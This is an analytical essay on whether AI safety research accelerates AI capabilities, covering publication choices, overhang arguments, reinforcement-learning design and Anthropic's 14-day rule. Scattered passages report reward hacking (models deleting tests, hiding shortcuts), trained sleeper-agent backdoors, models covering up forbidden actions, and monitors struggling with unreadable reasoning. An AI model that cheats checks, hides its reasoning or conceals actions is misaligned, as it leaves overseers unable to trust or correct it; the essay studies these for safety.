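If others would have done the whole project three months later, its safety benefit and its speed-up of AI progress both shrink, which doesn't change whether the project is worth doing. The judgment does change if others would soon have done only part of it. For example, a company will usually fix whatever stops it from selling a model, but it may not check whether the fix hides a deeper fault. A researcher who does that check contributes to safety and hardly speeds up AI progress.

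Short timelines leave less time for a speed-up to accumulate, but they can make each remaining day more valuable. They can also eliminate a project's benefit. If a project needs three years to make AI safer and dangerous AI arrives in one, the project will only have sped up AI.

The value of a day has probably risen over time. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano says bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week was no great loss, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk happened in any week of 2018. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says much the same about 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If that means halving a 10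 per cent risk in two years, a day is worth about 0.007 percentage points, close to the invented figure. But Amodei runs a company that was building such models in 2023, so he has a motive to believe slowing down then would have been pointless.

### Leaving useful work to others

The strictest policy is to avoid any work that makes models more useful. Companies already have good reasons to do such work and many more people to do it. Safety researchers are scarce, so even if this work caused no speed-up, they would do better to study the failures that the companies' methods won't fix.

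Christiano replies that safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up, so on average they add little. He also worries that if the safety community avoided all useful problems, it would never learn engineering and so would struggle to put its own ideas into practice.

He compares the strict policy to opposing improvements to the tax code in the hope that more painful taxes will make the public resist new ones. Taxes might stay lower, but each one would do more damage. Similarly, keeping AI bad at doing what people want might slow it down slightly while making the AI that exists worse. The comparison is less convincing if revenue from useful models funds the next one, as the revenue from coding agents suggests.

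Christiano's own test is whether there is a good argument that the research helps with an important failure. He is most enthusiastic about:

- making models reliable in situations that developers can't train on, or where even very rare failures are unacceptable
- getting correct answers to questions that people can't easily judge and nothing else can check
- fixing cases where a model apparently knows the truth, or knows what people want, and does something else
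- creating small laboratory examples of the failures that could eventually be catastrophic

The second of these would also let companies apply reinforcement learning to law, management and other fields where they now lack a good grader. Almost any commercially valuable improvement fixes some failure, so the test rules out little unless the researcher also asks whether a company would fix that failure anyway.

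A researcher choosing an employer faces the same trade-off. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards better safety practices. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies soon take more interest in it. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi objects that Anthropic makes its rivals race towards superintelligence as well as towards its safety standards, which he considers woefully inadequate. Amodei also concedes that a company can have some of this influence without leading. That weakens the safety case for being first, though not the case for working at a careful company.

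### Withholding results

A researcher can also do the work but keep the results secret from people who would use them to build stronger models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, made secrecy its default in 2018, as Nate Soares explained in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

Secrecy also keeps the discovery from other companies that would use it to make their models safer, which is why Amodei's strategy depends on publication. Suppose that five companies could each cause a disaster, and a method removes 0.01 points of risk at each company that uses it. Publishing the method removes 0.05 points if all five use it, and keeping it secret removes 0.01. At 0.0055 points of risk per day of speed-up, publication is the worse choice only if it speeds up AI by more than about a week. Few safety results would do that, but a much better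 training algorithm might.

Keeping a result secret within a laboratory doesn't stop that laboratory from using it to move faster. A researcher who wants to avoid speeding up AI would have to keep the result from their own employer too, which is rarely possible.

Publishing part of a result is often better. A researcher can describe a failure and the evidence for it but leave out the training recipe. A company might then cut whatever embarrasses it, however. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research has negotiated terms for its work inside OpenAI that address this. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions.

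### Safety gained against capability gained

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed judging safety work by how much it improves safety relative to general capabilities, among which they counted reasoning, planning and helpfulness. A method that helps a model notice unfamiliar inputs without raising its accuracy on familiar ones does well on this test. Most RL fine-tuning does badly because its purpose is to improve reasoning or helpfulness.

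The test needs a measure of safety that doesn't simply rise with capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether existing safety benchmarks met that condition. They combined each model's scores on standard ability tests into one capability score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it. The correlation was strong for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and for a test of moral judgement. It was very weak for one measure of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. More capable models scored as less safe on a test of hazardous knowledge.

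If a score rises with capability, developers will raise it without help from safety researchers, which is a good reason to work on something else. But a correlation across finished models doesn't show that a particular method of raising the score also makes a model more capable. For example, Anthropic's misalignment scores improve with model size, yet a specific fix might improve them without making the model more capable.

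Ratios can also favour small projects over large ones:

| | Risk removed | Cost of the speed-up | Ratio | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project A | 0.010 points | 0.001 points | 10 | 0.009 points |
| Project B | 0.100 points | 0.050 points | 2 | 0.050 points |

If the estimates are right, a researcher with time for only one of these projects should choose B. But people tend to overrate their own projects. If both projects remove only 40 per cent as much risk as the researcher expects, A still has a net benefit of 0.003 points, while B does harm. The ratio is therefore best used to judge how far the researcher can overestimate a project's benefit before the project does harm.

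### Slowing now and jumping later

Christiano also argues that holding back useful work gains much less time than it seems to. His argument has several steps.

1. If nobody makes AI more useful, people go on underestimating it and spend less on it.
2. Eventually they find out what it can do. They then increase spending quickly from a lower starting point.
3. The later jump takes back much of the earlier delay, so advanced AI arrives only a little later, and the final stretch is faster and more abrupt.
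4. Most effective safety work happens in that final stretch, when researchers can study reward hacking and deception in systems that really engage in them.

He would much prefer that training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion. A company that has just succeeded with a $1 billion run could probably raise $10 billion for the next one. After a $10 billion run, a tenfold increase would take $100 billion.

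Suppose some useful work makes the final stretch start 10 days earlier. It also uses up part of the overhang, so the final stretch lasts 6 days longer, and advanced AI arrives 4 days sooner. Safety researchers have lost 10 early days and gained 6 late ones. If a late day is worth three early ones, the 6 they gained are worth 18 early days, more than the 10 they lost. If the final stretch gets only 2 days longer, the gain is worth just 6 early days, and the work has done harm. So the argument holds only if late days are worth much more than early ones and the work makes the final stretch substantially longer.

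Anthropic's research on deception gives some evidence about the value of late days. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes a 2023 meeting at Anthropic where Evan Hubinger planned a version of Claude with a secret goal, to say "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger wanted to know whether RLHF would remove the deception, and Kaplan warned him not to assume it would fail. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, for which they had trained models to misbehave when a hidden trigger appeared. Standard safety training often failed to remove the behaviour, especially in the largest models. So researchers could already do useful work on deception with the models of 2023, despite Amodei's comparison with bacteria. But they learned more from the larger models, as we would expect from Christiano's argument.

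The most important objection is that delay also gives institutions time, and many of them don't need dangerous models to prepare. In his introduction to *Should we pace AI self-improvement* on his site Noahpinion, the blogger Noah Smith mentions better security around biology laboratories as one use of the time. Amodei says that society needs time for public deliberation about how to use AI. Scientific American reports that Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI so that society can catch up, though without many specifics. Passing a law or negotiating a treaty can take years however capable the models are. If this preparation matters as much as technical research, early delay is worth much more than Christiano assumes.

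The final stretch may also be short whatever anyone does beforehand. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* warns that AI could accelerate its own development just as extremely dangerous abilities appear and existing alignment methods stop working. In that case, most of the speed would come from AI doing research, and earlier spending would do little to lengthen the final stretch.

Christiano's argument gives more support to publishing a demonstration than to publishing a faster way to do reinforcement learning. A demonstration uses up an overhang by showing people what existing models can do, but a better training algorithm can add to one by letting companies get more from chips they already own.

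His first step was more plausible in 2023 than it is now, because few investors still overlook AI. If someone accepts the last step and believes the final stretch has begun, they have a reason to slow down now, while each day is worth the most. Amodei reaches that conclusion in 2026 from a similar view of when safety work is useful.

### Choices inside reinforcement learning

Building more environments mostly helps capability. Laboratories pay a great deal for them, and training on 363 office tasks even made Mehta and colleagues' model better at programming. But the quality of environments matters for safety. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that Amodei attributes incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*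 reports that the company is now strengthening its environments to improve alignment.

Removing broken tasks also speeds up training. Mechanize estimated that a laboratory spends $2,400 on compute for each task. If 1,000 of a laboratory's 10,000 tasks are broken, removing them saves $2.4 million and takes away 1,000 chances for the model to learn to cheat. A company has a strong financial reason to find tasks that waste compute, but less reason to look for tasks that a model can pass by cheating while its scores go up. A safety researcher is therefore likely to add more by looking for tasks that reward cheating.

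Releasing training code helps both safety and capabilities research. Anyone who reads Khatri and colleagues' results, for example, can skip many of the trial runs they used to find which methods were worth scaling up. University researchers have used DeepSeek's GRPO to study how corrupted checkers affect training and how new strategies emerge. The leading laboratories probably gain least, since they have their own code. A release may therefore do little to speed up the most advanced models but greatly increase the number of developers who can train capable agents, which brings its own risks. Nobody has measured the net effect.

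If a researcher working on reward hacking repairs a checker so that a model can no longer pass by deleting the tests, the model becomes both safer and more useful, and the company would probably have made the repair anyway. MacDiarmid and colleagues instead told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. This is much closer to pure safety work, because it limited the wider misbehaviour without stopping the cheating. A careless fix can make things worse, as when a penalty that Google applied by accident trained a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

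Better graders probably help capability more than anything else on this list, because they open up new fields to reinforcement learning. For example, partial credit let Mehta and colleagues' model learn from many tasks it couldn't complete. Graders can also help people supervise work they can't judge unaided, which is why Christiano wants more research on them. A researcher can shift the balance toward safety by choosing what to grade. A grader that detects fabricated evidence does more for safety than one that scores sales presentations. Researchers can also use a grader only to test finished models, so that it doesn't directly become a training reward.

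Testing models mostly helps safety. Apollo is placing six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for subverting safeguards, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. None of this makes a model more capable. Tests can still speed up AI in two ways. Developers can use a task with an automatic scorer as a training environment, and an impressive result can attract money and imitators, as the o1 charts may have done. Keeping the tasks private addresses the first problem with little downside.

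Research on how training generalises is the hardest to classify. Surge AI's experiments help laboratories learn which skills transfer, so that they can buy fewer tasks, while research on how cheating spreads helps them prevent some of it. Both are about how training on one thing changes behaviour elsewhere, so a good answer to one may well help with the other. Researchers have some control over whether their work helps safety or capabilities more, since they can measure whether honesty carries over to new tasks instead of whether programming skill does. No one has published an estimate of how much either kind of study has sped up AI.

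### Working to a deadline

Short timelines change what a researcher should do even if their work doesn't speed up AI, because some projects won't finish in time. Suppose one project takes a year and lowers the risk by 0.01 points, and another takes four years and lowers it by 0.03. Each helps only if it finishes before dangerous AI arrives.

| | Chance of finishing in time | Expected risk removed |
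| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year project, long timelines | 95% | 0.0095 points |
| Four-year project, long timelines | 70% | 0.0210 points |
| One-year project, short timelines | 70% | 0.0070 points |
| Four-year project, short timelines | 20% | 0.0060 points |

The slow project is more than twice as good if timelines are long but slightly worse if they are short, even though the research is the same.

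Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside models. Its long-term aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present problems, so the change is only indirect evidence that short timelines are altering research plans. Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and the company needs to find out why. Models are also getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than an earlier model's.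 If written reasoning becomes less useful to monitors, they will have to look at a model's internal activity instead, and a method that is ready in five years won't help with the models of 2027.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change by December 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly, with progress it could measure by experiment. The team may have changed course because it was running out of time, but disappointment with the older approach could explain much of the shift.

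According to Mathur, Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders, were to follow. Each move counts twice in the cost-benefit formula, because it adds to safety work and takes someone away from work that speeds up AI. The moves also let some people who know how to run large-scale reinforcement learning look for its faults.

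### Fourteen days for safety work first

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced a rule meant to separate safety work from capability work directly. When Anthropic finishes training its most capable model yet, its capability researchers must wait 14 days before using it in their work. During the wait, staff can use the model for security, alignment and other safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

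The direct delay is small. Suppose each new model makes research 10 per cent faster than the previous one did. A company that goes without the new model for 14 days loses 14 × (1 − 1/1.1), or about 1.3 days of progress. With a 90-day wait, it would lose about 8 days. If the new model doubled the pace of research, the 14-day wait would delay progress by a week. These figures apply only to the company that waits, so the effect on the whole field is smaller. Safety researchers get up to two weeks with the best model while their colleagues in capability research use the old one.

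The benefit depends on who decides what counts as safety work. For example, Anthropic could reasonably classify repairing faulty reinforcement learning environments as alignment work, since broken environments contributed to past incidents, and use its newest model for the job from the first day. But the repaired environments would also make the next model more capable. Better graders and studies of generalisation raise the same problem. A company under competitive pressure has an incentive to interpret the exemption broadly.

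At present Anthropic decides for itself what falls on each side of the line. The blog Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay allows for an evaluator to judge this, but doesn't commit anyone to checking the 14 days, recording which jobs used the new model or publishing the record. The blog quotes Amodei's warning against trusting "self-regulation by large tech companies" to solve the whole problem. He meant this as an argument for legislation, but it applies equally well to the 14-day rule. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

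An outside evaluator could make the rule much easier to trust. Anthropic could list the exempt kinds of work before it trains a model and log every job that uses the model during the 14-day wait. The evaluator could review a random sample of those jobs. For mixed cases, such as repaired environments, Anthropic could keep the results out of capability training until the wait ends.

Someone checking a log of exempt jobs would need extensive access. Anthropic has promised evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and METR has already worked inside the company, but Zvi reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully provided that access, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI's agreements do let assessors see source code, training data, model checkpoints and monitoring systems when an assessment needs them, and checking the log would require much the same.
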